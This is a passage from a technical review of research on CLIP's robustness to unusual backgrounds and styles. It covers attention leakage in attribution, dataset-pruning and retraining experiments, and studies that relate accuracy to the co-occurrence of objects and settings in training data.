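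*Where Not to Learn* (2026) presents a training method that penalises a network when its attribution falls outside the object. The resulting heat maps are more concentrated on the object, but the paper warns that this "does not by itself demonstrate reduced causal reliance on background content".

One reason is that a patch's internal representation can contain information from elsewhere in the image. After several layers of attention, the patches on a cow may also encode the beach. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, measured this kind of leakage between parts of the same object. ("Metonymy" is a figure of speech in which a related thing stands for another.)

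Researchers used photographs of birds with labels for features such as beak shape and wing colour. For each body part, they trained a simple classifier to predict the labels from that part's patches alone. They then compared how well each part's patches predicted its own features with how well other parts' patches predicted those same features. If the head's patches encoded only the head, they should be much worse than the wing's patches at predicting wing colour.

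Some overlap is natural, because a bird's head and wings often have related colours. Aniraj and colleagues therefore ran each test in two ways. With late masking, the whole image passed through the network before they separated the parts. With early masking, they blocked attention between parts at every layer, so no information could leak between them. For CLIP ViT-B/16, the advantage of the correct part was 0.025 with late masking and 0.062 with early masking, where a perfect classifier scores 1. On photographs of faces, where features such as a hat and a smile are less closely related, the advantage was 0.040 with late masking and 0.272 with early masking. CLIPpy, a version of CLIP that locates objects much better, leaked about as much, with 0.037 and 0.261 on faces.

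These experiments did not measure leakage from the background into the object, but the same exchange of information makes it possible. Whether it affects CCI depends on which layers block attention. The main text of *Concept Regions Matter* describes blocking attention at every layer, which would largely prevent leakage, but the supplement describes blocking it only in the final block of layers, which saves computing time. By then, the cow's patches may already contain information about the beach, so CCI would attribute the beach's influence to the cow and label some background-driven errors as object-driven.

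Leakage could also distort comparisons between networks of different sizes. A ViT-L/14 has twice as many layers as a ViT-B/16, which gives patches more opportunities to exchange information. If more background information leaks into the object's patches as networks grow, CCI will undercount background-driven errors most in the largest models. Aniraj and colleagues tested only small and base-sized networks, so how much this affects larger ones is unknown.

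## Retraining on altered datasets

Swapped backgrounds and heat maps only describe how a finished model behaves, so researchers retrain models to find out which part of the training caused that behaviour. They change one property of the training data, train a new model with the same network and method, and check whether the robustness disappears. If CLIP recognises cows on beaches because it learned from thousands of such photographs, a CLIP model trained without them should do worse on cows on beaches and about as well as before on everything else.

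Retraining on altered datasets is the strongest test of the coverage explanation because it changes the suspected cause directly. But training even a ViT-B/32 on 200 million captioned images takes several days on eight A100 GPUs, so most of the models in these experiments are far smaller than the largest CLIP models.

### Images or captions

In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues set out to separate the effect of CLIP's captions from that of its images. They collected the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photographs and trained two ResNet-50 models on those photographs. They trained the first with CLIP's method and the Flickr text, and the second as an ordinary classifier with ImageNet's labels. The two models followed roughly the same trend line, and both were far less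 robust than OpenAI's CLIP. Giving the first model OpenAI's trained text network raised its accuracy but not its effective robustness.

Fang and colleagues also tried the reverse, keeping the images and dropping nearly all of the language. They trained a ViT-B/16 on the photographs in YFCC-15M without captions, then trained it to recognize ImageNet's classes using the 1.7 million photographs whose text named exactly one class. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model that used every caption. The two models had similar effective robustness. Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP's robustness comes from a more diverse set of training images. Their experiments show that the images matter far more than the captions, but the role of diversity is an interpretation, because YFCC differs from ImageNet in many ways and they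 did not vary diversity by itself.

In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) compared six sources of captioned images by training ResNet-50 CLIP models on 5 to 15 million images from each. No source was best on every test. Stock photographs from Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches, while RedCaps, a set of 12 million images from 350 hand-picked Reddit forums, gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. Reddit users' snapshots may resemble ObjectNet's photographs of household objects more than stock photographs do, so coverage of similar images could explain this result, but the researchers did not examine backgrounds separately.

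Nguyen and colleagues then mixed the sources. A model trained on 7.5 million YFCC images and 7.5 million LAION images had effective robustness between that of models trained on 15 million images from either source alone. Using all 30 million images gave nearly the same trend line as the smaller mixture. On ImageNet-R, training on the larger mixture gave lower effective robustness than training on the LAION set alone, even though the mixture contains every image in that set and therefore at least as many examples of each object in each setting or style. This is hard to reconcile with any account that depends on the number of relevant images. The proportions seem to matter more than the counts, as they do for the ideal context weight.

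### Removing the closest matches

Neither study identified which images in a web collection produce the robustness. In 2023, Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested the simplest candidate, training images that closely resemble the test images. They removed duplicates from LAION-400M, leaving about 200 million images. Deleting the 50, 100 or 150 million images most similar to a test set lowered accuracy on that set much more than deleting the same number at random, while deleting the least similar images did little harm. But cuts this large remove much more than near-copies. For a test set of sketches, they would also remove many unrelated drawings and many ordinary photographs of the same classes.

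The main experiment used a narrower rule, deleting only the LAION images whose CLIP embeddings were closer to a test image's than any ImageNet image's were. Mayilvahanan and colleagues applied this rule to six test sets, separately and together. Each time, they trained a new CLIP model (a ViT-B/32) on the remaining LAION images and ImageNet's training images.

The closest training image to any test image is then one from ImageNet, so the new training set is no closer to the test images than ImageNet is. If the new model is still more robust than an ImageNet classifier, closer matches can't explain the extra robustness.

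| Test set used for pruning | Images deleted | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50.21% | 72.90% | 43.99% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8,342,783 | 44.78% | 69.35% | 44.12% |
| ImageNet-R | 5,735,749 | 46.92% | 69.48% | 45.08% |
| ObjectNet | 266,025 | 50.14% | 72.82% | 43.73% |
| All six test sets | 12,352,759 | 44.12% | 67.88% | 44.39% |

Removing the training images closest to ImageNet-Sketch lowered accuracy on the sketches from 50.21% to 44.78%. The trend line for ImageNet classifiers predicts only about 14% for a model with the same ImageNet accuracy (68.34%). The model's lead over that prediction therefore shrank from about 36 points to about 31, so the removed images account for roughly 15% of the original lead.

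For backgrounds, ObjectNet is the most relevant of these tests. Accuracy on it fell only from 43.99% to 43.73%, and even that drop may be chance, since models pruned for other test sets scored between 44.12% and 45.33% on ObjectNet. The rule deleted only about 0.13% of the training images, because LAION was hardly closer to ObjectNet than ImageNet was. The result rules out near-copies of ObjectNet photographs in LAION as the reason CLIP does well on ObjectNet. It provides little evidence about other kinds of coverage, which the pruning hardly changed.

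The rule leaves pair coverage almost intact, because photographs of chairs in washrooms stay in LAION unless they closely match a test photograph. It also preserves general variety, since the data still shows chairs in many other rooms and many other objects in washrooms. Where ImageNet contains a very close match to a test photograph, the rule deletes almost nothing.

### Removing a whole style

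The next experiment removed all images of one kind, whether or not they resembled a test image. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) separated LAION's photographs from its renditions, such as sketches, paintings and graphics. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand, trained classifiers on 13,000 of them, and set the confidence thresholds high enough to give 98% precision on held-out images. This produced LAION-Natural, with 57 million photographs, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million renditions. They left out most of the remaining images as too ambiguous.

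They also removed misplaced images from the test sets, such as photographs in a set meant for renditions. The table shows average accuracy on these cleaned sets for ViT-B/32 models, each trained on 57 million images.

| Training data | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| LAION-Natural | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| LAION-Natural, with 13 million images swapped for renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

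Models trained without renditions were less than half as accurate on renditions as models trained with them, but slightly more accurate on photographs. The drop in accuracy on renditions was similar for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images. Replacing 13 million photographs with renditions restored accuracy on renditions and barely reduced accuracy on photographs.

CLIP evidently needs training examples of a style, but not of the particular test picture. This explains why the 2023 experiment seemed to show that resemblance between training and test images matters little, while the 2024 one seemed to show that it matters a great deal. After the 2023 pruning for all six test sets, at least 6.4% of the training images were still renditions, compared with at least 7.9% before. That left more than 11 million renditions, enough for a network to learn what drawings look like even without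 the ones closest to the test images. LAION-Natural, the dataset used in the 2024 experiment, has almost none.

For backgrounds, the equivalent would be to remove every image of a beach from the data, not just those with cows. A model trained without any beach images could fail to recognize cows on beaches, even if it would do well when only the images of cows on beaches were removed.

Models trained on LAION-Natural, which excludes renditions, had about the same effective robustness on photographs as models trained on unfiltered LAION. This held across ObjectNet, ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-A (photographs that an earlier network misclassified). CLIP's advantage over ImageNet classifiers on such tests therefore does not come from the drawings and paintings in its training data.

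### Missing combinations of class and style

Mayilvahanan and colleagues left open whether CLIP could recognise a sketch of a dog after learning only from photographs of dogs and sketches of cats. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested this with DomainNet, a dataset that shows the same classes in six styles: photographs, clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and quick doodles. They divided the classes into two groups and always tested the model on the second group in one style, for example on sketches of dogs. The model could answer with a class from either group.

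Their basic training set consisted mostly of photographs and covered every class. They then added other styles, or sketches of some classes, and kept the total number of images roughly constant. These are the results on sketches for CLIP models with a ResNet-50:

| Sketches in the training data | Without other styles | With other styles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5% | 30.1% |
| Sketches of the first group of classes | 19.2% | 28.1% |
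| Sketches of things that are not possible answers | 27.1% | 36.9% |
| Sketches of both groups, including the tested classes | – | 44.3% |

Adding clip art, paintings and the other styles to the training data raised the model's accuracy on sketches from 19.5% to 30.1%, even though its DomainNet training images included no sketches. That is about 43% of the improvement seen when the training data included sketches of the tested classes, which brought accuracy to 44.3%. Training on varied styles can therefore help a model with a style it has not learned directly. The benefit was uneven, though, and some added styles slightly lowered accuracy on others. Ordinary classifiers also became more robust with more styles, so the benefit does not depend on CLIP's training method.

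More surprisingly, sketches of the first group did not help with sketches of the second. Alone, they left accuracy almost unchanged, and combined with the other styles, they lowered it from 30.1% to 28.1%. Kempf and colleagues suspected a shortcut. Every sketch in the training data showed a class from the first group, so the model could treat the sketched style as evidence for those classes and be more likely to label a sketch of a dog "cat". To check, they replaced these sketches with sketches of things that were not possible answers. Accuracy rose to 27.1% without the other styles and 36.9% with them.

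Adding backgrounds to a dataset could also make some objects harder to recognise. If beaches enter a dataset only through photographs of cows and dogs, the data covers more settings, but a beach becomes evidence against "camel". A camel on a beach may then be harder to recognise than if the data had contained no beaches. Whether broader data lowers the context weight depends on how evenly the new backgrounds are spread across the classes.

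CLIP failed most clearly on doodles. Even with all the other styles in its training data, a model scored only 1.7% on doodles of the second group, compared with 50.7% on doodles of the first. Half of the captions for the added images had named the style, which might have encouraged CLIP to treat doodles separately. Kempf and colleagues retrained the model with captions that never mentioned style. The embeddings of doodles moved closer to those of other images, but accuracy on doodles of the second group fell to 0.7%.

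The researchers then examined the networks' internal processing. For clip art and sketches, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks an embedding down into simpler features. Models trained on more styles shared more of their most important features between styles, with an increase of 7.1 percentage points for clip art and 4.1 for sketches. For doodles, they mapped the circuit for each class, meaning the units that contributed most to recognising it and the connections between them. Doodle circuits scored 0.218 on a measure of similarity across styles, compared with 0.268 for the other styles.

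Kempf and colleagues conclude that the network had learned a partly separate way of recognising doodles, which worked only for the classes it had learned as doodles. In the toy model, the bonus *c* for familiar pairs represents this special-case learning. Their evidence is correlational, because they did not change the network's circuits to see whether accuracy improved.

These results suggest a new interpretation of the 2023 pruning experiment. After pruning removed the closest matches to ImageNet-Sketch, LAION still had millions of sketches of other things, much like the training data in the most successful condition here. Kempf and colleagues propose that CLIP combined what it had learned about sketches with what it had learned about each class, but they say more work is needed to rule out other factors.

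### Animals at new camera sites

Wildlife cameras provide a test much closer to the example of a cow on a beach. The iWildCam dataset contains photographs of 182 kinds of animal from cameras in fixed positions. One test set contains photographs taken by the training cameras on different days, and another contains photographs from cameras absent from the training data. As in Beery and colleagues' tests, a new camera changes the lighting and angle as well as the background.

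In *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) pretrained networks on many altered versions of ImageNet and iNaturalist. They then trained each network further on iWildCam's 129,809 training images and measured its effective robustness to new cameras.

The number of pretraining images mattered most. Robustness fell with fewer images, but pretraining on as few as 25,000 still gave a clear benefit over no pretraining, while 5,000 gave almost no benefit. Variety within classes had no visible effect. In one test, each of 16 broad classes drew its images from 4, 8 or 12 narrower classes, with the total number of images fixed, and the trend lines were nearly identical. For a fixed total, it also made no difference whether the dataset had more classes or more images per class.

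"Variety" here means the number of dog breeds, and photographs of four breeds may show as many different backgrounds as photographs of twelve. This result therefore may not be evidence against broad training data as the cause of robustness.

Ramanujan and colleagues also pretrained some networks only on ImageNet's 400 animal classes and others only on its 600 classes of inanimate objects, with about 600,000 images in each set. Both groups were about equally robust to new cameras. The object photographs contained very few animals in any setting (in a separate sample of ImageNet images, only 1.1% had labels of both kinds). Pretraining must therefore have helped in some way other than by showing animals against many backgrounds. Even pretraining on computer-generated fractals, which contain neither animals nor scenery, gave a small benefit.

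Pretraining may give the network useful features for recognising shapes and textures before it trains on iWildCam. It could then learn to recognise the animals quickly and rely less on what each camera usually shows. Better object recognition would therefore lower the context weight without any help from pair coverage. This would also explain why data quantity matters here but did not in Taori and colleagues' tests on subsets of ImageNet, where the networks were not pretrained. Ramanujan and colleagues did not measure reliance on backgrounds, so this remains a guess.

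They also ran a preliminary test of OpenAI's CLIP models, which were pretrained on 400 million images. After further training on iWildCam, these models fell on the same trend line as networks pretrained on ImageNet, so the web-scale data brought no additional robustness to new cameras. The result may not apply to zero-shot CLIP, because the further training could have taught the models new associations between animals and camera sites.

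### Experiments that withhold backgrounds

The experiments with renditions show how networks learn combinations in general, but they vary style rather than background, so they don't measure how well CLIP recognizes a cow on a beach. Turning a photograph into a sketch changes the object itself, and many sketches have no background. In the toy model, a missing style mostly weakens the object evidence, while a misleading background doesn't change that evidence but pushes the score in the opposite direction.

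No published study appears to have removed images with chosen pairs of object and background from a web-scale dataset and retrained CLIP on the rest. The most similar experiments are much smaller, and most use computer-generated images, which let researchers control exactly which pairs appear.

For *PUG* (2023), researchers at Meta and the Mila institute used a video-game engine to render 70 animals on 64 backgrounds, in every combination of animal, background, size, texture and camera position. A ResNet-50 trained on 50 of the backgrounds scored 80% on the other 14. With only 30 backgrounds in training, accuracy on the remaining 34 was much lower. Every animal appeared equally often on every training background, so the background carried no information about the animal. The networks still made mistakes on new backgrounds, which suggests that variety also helps a network pick out an animal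 from unfamiliar surroundings. Part of the benefit of more backgrounds may come from the larger number of images. When the researchers added the held-out backgrounds for only some of the animals, accuracy on the other animals fell, just as partial exposure to sketches had hurt CLIP.

In *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?*, Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) used scenes from the PUG collection with 32 kinds of animal and 10 backgrounds, and kept some animals off some backgrounds during training. Networks trained from scratch with labels scored at least 99.8% on familiar pairs of animal and background and less than 0.01% on new ones. The scoring exaggerates the failure, because an answer counted only if the network named both the animals and the background correctly. A network that recognised every animal but always guessed its usual background would score zero on new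 pairs.

Encoders pretrained on ImageNet did better on the missing pairs than models trained from scratch, and DINOv2 and SigLIP2, which were pretrained on much larger collections, did better still. This is the closest existing result to the missing test, and it shows that large-scale pretraining can make up for pairs that are absent from later training. But Brady and colleagues did not remove the pairs from the pretraining data. If the web collections already contained similar animals in similar settings, that coverage could explain the improvement.

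They also supplied the missing pairs without new photographs. They trained a second network to generate a scene from separate codes for the animals and the background, recombined the codes to generate new pairs, and trained the encoder on the generated images. Accuracy on the missing pairs rose considerably.

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, varied the number of images and the number of combinations separately. They took two properties, such as shape and colour, with *n* values each, and trained networks on only *k* combinations for each value. With *n* = 4 and *k* = 2, for example, training covers 8 of the 16 combinations. More images of the same combinations did not improve accuracy on the missing ones, but more values and more combinations did.

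With enough combinations, the networks began to represent an image as the sum of one vector for each property. If a network represented animals and backgrounds in this way, then

u(camel, beach) = u(camel, desert) + u(cow, beach) − u(cow, desert)

where u is the network's representation of an image. It could handle a camel on a beach after learning only the three pairs on the right. Uselis and colleagues prove that, with this structure, two combinations per value are enough to generalise to all the others. This is how general variety could work without pair coverage. When they tested CLIP and DINO encoders, accuracy on missing combinations was above chance but far from perfect, so these models seem to have the structure only in part.

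Real footage gives a similar result, but with more confounding. In *Animal Detection in Man-made Environments* (2019), detectors trained on 1,000 video frames per animal did much better when those frames came from the same videos as the test frames than when they came from other videos. Training on about 1,200 frames per animal from the start of every video also gave better results than training on 10,000 from a smaller selection of complete videos. Frames from one video share the individual animal, the camera and the light as well as the background, so background coverage can explain only part of the difference.

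Other researchers have added unusual pairs to the training data instead of withholding them. *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations* (2021) reports that swapping backgrounds during training improved the ImageNet-9 results of three methods that learn without labels, especially on misleading backgrounds. Swapping generally worked at least as well as removing the background. *Seeing Beyond the Scene* (2025) studies the recognition of human actions in video. Training on data that broke the link between action and scene made models more robust to mismatched scenes but less accurate on ordinary videos. The toy model predicts this tradeoff when the only change is a lower context weight.

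A direct test would train two CLIP models on LAION, one without any photographs of cows on beaches and the other without the same number of other cow photographs. If the first model did worse than the second on cows on beaches but equally well on cows in swimming pools, pair coverage would be the likely explanation. If both did equally well on cows on beaches, CLIP would not need the pair in its training data. The main difficulty would be finding the beach photographs, because many captions don't mention the background and an image classifier would miss some. Mayilvahanan and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by discarding every doubtful image, which removed most of LAION. In this test, only doubtful photographs of cows would need to be discarded.

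There is already some indirect evidence that CLIP can handle pairs of objects that never appear together in its pretraining data. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, collected images with combinations of objects absent from that data and could accurately predict CLIP's performance on them from how often each object occurred individually. However, *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) reports that CLIP's accuracy also correlates strongly with how often concepts occur together.

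## Counting which things appear together in the training data

If pair coverage explains CLIP's robustness, CLIP should be less accurate on objects and backgrounds that rarely appear together in its training data, after adjusting for how common each one is. The adjustment is needed because a pair can be rare simply because the object is rare. Photographs of yaks in snow are rarer than photographs of cows in snow partly because yaks are rare, and a model trained on few yaks may fail to recognise them against any background.

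The two most direct tests seem to give conflicting results on whether rare pairs are a problem for CLIP. One is by Wiedemer and colleagues, and the other is by Qu and Xie (2025) in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*. Much of the difference arises because the two studies used different tasks.

### Pointwise mutual information

Qu and Xie measured pairs by their pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two things occur together with how often they would by chance:

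PMI(x, y) = ln[ p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y)) ]

Here p(x) is the share of captions that mention x, and p(x, y) is the share that mention both x and y. A PMI of zero means that x and y occur together exactly as often as they would by chance. Suppose that, out of a million captions, 10,000 mention "cow", 30,000 mention "grass", 20,000 mention "beach", 20,000 mention "mountain" and 100 mention "yak".

| Pair | Captions expected by chance | Actual captions | PMI |
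|---|---|---|---|
| Cow and grass | 300 | 2,400 | ln 8 = 2.08 |
| Cow and beach | 200 | 50 | ln 0.25 = −1.39 |
| Yak and mountain | 2 | 30 | ln 15 = 2.71 |

The yak and mountain pair has the highest pointwise mutual information (PMI) but the fewest captions. PMI depends on proportions, so it stays the same when a dataset grows without changing those proportions.

PMI is therefore closely related to the ideal context weight. In the earlier example, pasture was the setting for 95% of cow photographs, 5% of camel photographs and half of all photographs. Its PMI is ln(0.95/0.5) = 0.64 with cows and ln(0.05/0.5) = −2.30 with camels. The difference, 2.94, equals the ideal weight for that dataset.

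A model that uses context sensibly will do better on object-background pairs with high pointwise mutual information (PMI), even if it has learned no pair as a special case. A rise in accuracy with PMI is evidence that the model still uses context, but it could come from general use of context or from an added advantage on familiar pairs. To separate these explanations, researchers would need pairs with the same PMI but very different counts in the training data.

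### Generated images of odd pairs

Qu and Xie took their counts from the captions of LAION-400M and built a test set called GenPairs:

1. They reduced the caption words to their dictionary forms and kept the 21,718 that occurred more than 10,000 times.
2. They calculated the PMI of every pair, adding a small constant to the counts so that pairs that never occurred also had a value.
3. They chose 200,000 pairs in which one word named an ImageNet class and the other named something that a picture can show.
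4. A language model wrote a caption for each pair, and the image generator Flux.1-dev drew it.
5. A CLIP ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M chose among ImageNet's class names.

Accuracy rose steadily with PMI (r = 0.97) and was 14 points higher for the top 5% of pairs than for the bottom 5%. Averaging the PMI of all word pairs in each caption, instead of using only the chosen pair, raised the correlation to 0.99 and the gap to 18 points.

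The 14-point gap is 30% in relative terms, which implies accuracies of about 47% and 33%, or a gap of 0.6 in log-odds. The correlation measures how closely average accuracy follows PMI, not how much PMI matters for one image. Because CLIP is either right or wrong about each image, a 14-point gap would give a correlation below 0.1 across individual images.

Caption words are also an imperfect guide to what pictures show. Qu and Xie matched each ImageNet class by the last word of its name, so "pot pie" has the PMI of "pie". One of the paper's high-PMI examples is a pot pie with a chart, presumably because so many captions mention pie charts.

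CLIP's mistakes could help separate the explanations. It recognised a music speaker with a cable wrapped around it, but labelled a speaker with butter melting on it "joystick" and a rifle with a muffin on it "Dutch oven". The rifle mistake looks like an effect of context, because Dutch ovens are associated with food. The speaker mistake does not, and might instead reflect a lack of training on speakers alongside unusual objects. Sorting all the mistakes this way would show which kind is more common.

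Larger networks narrowed the gap only slightly. Among four models trained on LAION-400M, the gap fell from 14.8 points for the smallest, ViT-B/32, to 13.4 for the largest, EVA01-g/14. If larger models gave context much less weight, the gap should have narrowed more, unless the larger model's accuracies lie in a range where the same gap in points corresponds to a smaller difference in log-odds.

*Stranger Things* (Gairola, Xie and colleagues, 2026) also compared networks by size and by training data. It used a version of PMI that runs from −1 to 1 and counted pairs of objects in COCO, a set of about 117,000 photographs with labels for 80 kinds of object. The measure captures which objects usually go together, but not which pairs CLIP learned from, because CLIP's training data is not COCO. The paper's generated test set, STRANGE-Bench, has 5,523 scenes in which an object appears with other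 objects that are typical or atypical for it. The table shows how much better each model scored when the other objects were typical.

| What changes | Models | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, with ViT-B/16 | CLIP, 400 million pairs → OpenCLIP, 2 billion pairs | 10.8 → 14.7 |
| Training data, with base-sized networks | DINO → DINOv2 → DINOv3 | 19.3 → 21.5 → 23.9 |
| Network size, trained on LAION-2B | OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 → ViT-H/14 | 16.5 → 11.0 |
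| Network size, with DINOv3's data | ViT-S → ViT-H+ | 28.1 → 19.8 |

The data comparisons are imperfect because the image source or the training method changes along with the number of images. Still, if raw counts of each pair were what mattered, the models trained on more data should have had smaller gaps. The result is easier to explain if proportions matter. Larger networks did narrow the gap, by about a third from ViT-B/32 to ViT-H/14, but better object recognition could explain this as well as a lower context weight could. The conversion to log-odds does not apply to these scores, because they measure how well a model ranks images or labels them with several objects.

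### Objects pasted into real photographs

Qu and Xie acknowledge that image generators may handle uncommon prompts poorly. If Flux draws a worse speaker when the caption also mentions butter, CLIP's accuracy will fall as PMI falls, even if the butter doesn't affect CLIP.

Their second test, ImageNet-Paste, largely avoids this problem because the main object comes from a real photograph. They generated a picture of each accompanying object, cut it out, shrank it to at most 10% of the photograph's size and pasted it at a random position. The correlation with PMI fell to 0.75, but the gap was still 10 points. A small pasted object leaves most of the evidence for the main object unchanged, so this gap is better evidence of a context weight than the GenPairs gap. The ImageNet-Paste gap could also include a penalty for unfamiliar pairs.

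Qu and Xie then fine-tuned (further trained) CLIP on ImageNet photographs with pasted objects. The gap on new pasted images fell to 1 point. But accuracy on GenPairs followed PMI about as closely as after fine-tuning on unedited photographs. CLIP may have learned to ignore small pasted objects without changing how it treats objects that belong to the scene.

Gairola and colleagues found that training on pasted objects can carry over. They fine-tuned DINOv3 to name every object in COCO photographs.

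| Fine-tuning images | Gap on generated scenes | Score on pairs that never occur together in COCO | Gap on real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard photographs | 22.2 | 62.6 | 5.5 |
| With objects pasted from other photographs | 4.3 | 86.5 | 3.7 |
| With real and generated objects pasted in | −0.7 | 95.0 | 4.1 |

The outcomes probably differed in part because the tasks did. Qu and Xie's model had to name only the main object, so it could succeed by ignoring whatever was pasted in. Gairola and colleagues' model also had to name the pasted objects, which required it to recognise each object alongside things it doesn't usually appear with. The gap on real photographs shrank much less, so part of the improvement may be specific to generated scenes.

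Pasting objects at random weakens the link between objects that usually appear together and also adds pairs missing from the training data, so the improvement is consistent with both less use of context and broader training data. Gairola and colleagues also tried removing companion objects, by painting out one kind of object in training photographs that contained two. The gap on generated scenes fell only from 20.0 to 18.2 points, and the score on pairs that never occur together in COCO fell from 67.2 to 65.8. They conclude that models learn to disregard context when it varies, and that deleting it does not have the same effect. However, their procedure changed only about 30% of the photographs, and models could still benefit from using typical companions in the rest.

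### Questions about pictures

Qu and Xie next tested LLaVA-1.5, which combines CLIP with a language model. They trained one version with a CLIP network pretrained on LAION-400M and compared it with the public version, which uses OpenAI's CLIP. Both versions answered questions about photographs from VQAv2, a general test, and TextVQA, which requires reading text in the picture. For each question, Qu and Xie averaged the PMI of all the word pairs in the question and its correct answer.

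| Test | Image network | Gap between top and bottom 5% | Correlation with PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextVQA | CLIP trained on LAION-400M | 15 points | 0.70 |
| | OpenAI's CLIP | 10 points | 0.76 |
| VQAv2, open-ended questions | CLIP trained on LAION-400M | 15 points | 0.62 |
| | OpenAI's CLIP | 13 points | 0.73 |
| VQAv2, yes-or-no questions | CLIP trained on LAION-400M | 4 points | 0.80 |

Replacing the smallest CLIP network with the largest narrowed the gaps slightly, from 16.1 to 15.3 points on TextVQA and from 15.8 to 14.0 on open-ended VQAv2 questions. The gaps showed no steady trend across the sizes in between.

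Qu and Xie attribute these gaps to CLIP, but the language model could also produce them. It learned from text in which the same words tend to appear together, so it can more easily guess an answer without using the picture when the question and answer are a likely combination. LLaVA was more likely to answer "yes" to questions with high-PMI words. Qu and Xie measured this on questions whose correct answer was "yes", so answering "yes" more often raised accuracy. The two versions could have similar results because OpenAI's private data resembles LAION, as Qu and Xie suggest, or equally because both versions use the same language model. These tests are therefore weaker evidence about vision than the tests with pasted objects. Other failures of multimodal assistants are hard to attribute to vision for the same reason.

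### Combinations absent from the training data

Wiedemer and colleagues tested CLIP on retrieval, which meant finding the photograph that matched a given caption and the caption that matched a given photograph. The photographs and captions came from two standard collections, Flickr-1K and COCO-5K.

They looked for 945 kinds of object in each training set. An object counted as present in a training example only if its name appeared in the caption and RAM++, an image-tagging program, found it in the picture. A test combination counted as new if every object in it appeared somewhere in the training data but no single training example contained them all.

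Between 17% and 44% of the caption-to-photograph tests involved new combinations, depending on the training set. For photograph-to-caption tests the share was 89–98%, because photographs often contain background objects that captions leave out. Larger training sets generally had fewer new combinations.

The 11 CLIP models used ResNets or vision transformers and had learned from four kinds of data:

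- Conceptual Captions, in versions with 3 million and 12 million images;
- YFCC-15M;
- LAION-400M;
- SynthCI-30M, a set of 30 million generated images.

Wiedemer and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the right match was among CLIP's top ten results. CLIP found photographs from captions about as well for new combinations as for known ones. It found captions from photographs slightly less well for new combinations, but its success rate was still high.

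They then tried to predict success from how often each object appeared in training by itself. For a test example with n objects, they used the geometric mean of the frequencies:

f_avg = (f₁ · f₂ · … · fₙ)^(1/n)

If one object appears a million times and another 100 times, the geometric mean is 10,000, while the ordinary average is about 500,000, so the rare object lowers the geometric mean much more. Wiedemer and colleagues chose this measure because they assumed that CLIP must recognise each object independently, so that the chances of success multiply. Success rose with f_avg for every model, on both new and known combinations. The researchers conclude that CLIP learns objects separately and can recombine them, and that the rarest object limits success.

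This is good evidence that CLIP does not need exact combinations in its training data. It also supports the idea that stronger object evidence is one source of robustness, since images of an object help regardless of what else appears in them. We can infer little from it about how much weight CLIP gives to context. Wiedemer and colleagues did not test whether PMI would improve their predictions, so PMI could still affect success among examples with the same f_avg.

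### Why the two results can both hold

In retrieval, the caption names the accompanying objects, so butter in the picture is further evidence for the caption "butter melting on a music speaker". In Qu and Xie's classification test, the correct answer names only the speaker, so the butter can only hurt accuracy. For example, the speaker might add 3.0 to the score for "music speaker" and 2.9 to the score for "joystick". If the butter lowers the first score by 0.2 and leaves the second unchanged, CLIP answers "joystick", even though it recognized the speaker and the butter well enough to find the right caption.

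Unusual combinations of objects can make retrieval easier. Many photographs in COCO could match a caption about a surfer on a wave, but perhaps only one could match a caption about a horse and a toothbrush. CLIP could find that photograph by recognising just one of the two objects, and the test allows it ten attempts. This advantage could hide some difficulty with new combinations.

The two studies also define a rare combination differently. If two objects each appear in 1,000 of 3 million training examples, only 0.3 examples would be expected to contain both by chance, so finding none does not show that the objects appear together less often than chance would predict. If each appears in 1 million of 400 million examples, 2,500 would be expected to contain both, and finding none would be remarkable. PMI distinguishes these cases, but a count of zero does not.

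Wiedemer and colleagues also counted a combination as new unless all its objects appeared together in one training example. A dog, a frisbee, a bench and an umbrella could therefore be a new combination even if every pair among them was common. Their rule also misses objects that appear in a training photograph but not in its caption. Many of their new combinations, which came from everyday photographs, were therefore probably ordinary. Qu and Xie, by contrast, deliberately included pairs as strange as a muffin on a rifle.

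Flawed images could explain some of the remaining difference, though probably not all of it. Gairola and colleagues asked people to list the objects in 200 scenes from an early version of STRANGE-Bench. People named the main object in 98.3% of scenes where it appeared alone and 97.3% where it appeared with objects that never accompany it in COCO. A fine-tuned DINOv3 identified it in 98.0% and 67.0%, so a network can still misidentify objects in generated images of odd pairs that are clear to people. These results don't establish that the images in GenPairs are clear, because they came from another generator and cover far more unusual words. But the 10-point gap on edited photographs also suggests that flawed images are not the main cause.

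### Counts for objects and their settings

Most of these results concern objects that appear together, and backgrounds may behave differently. Wiedemer and colleagues expect their findings to extend to pairs of foreground and background, but did not test this because their method for finding concepts covers only objects.

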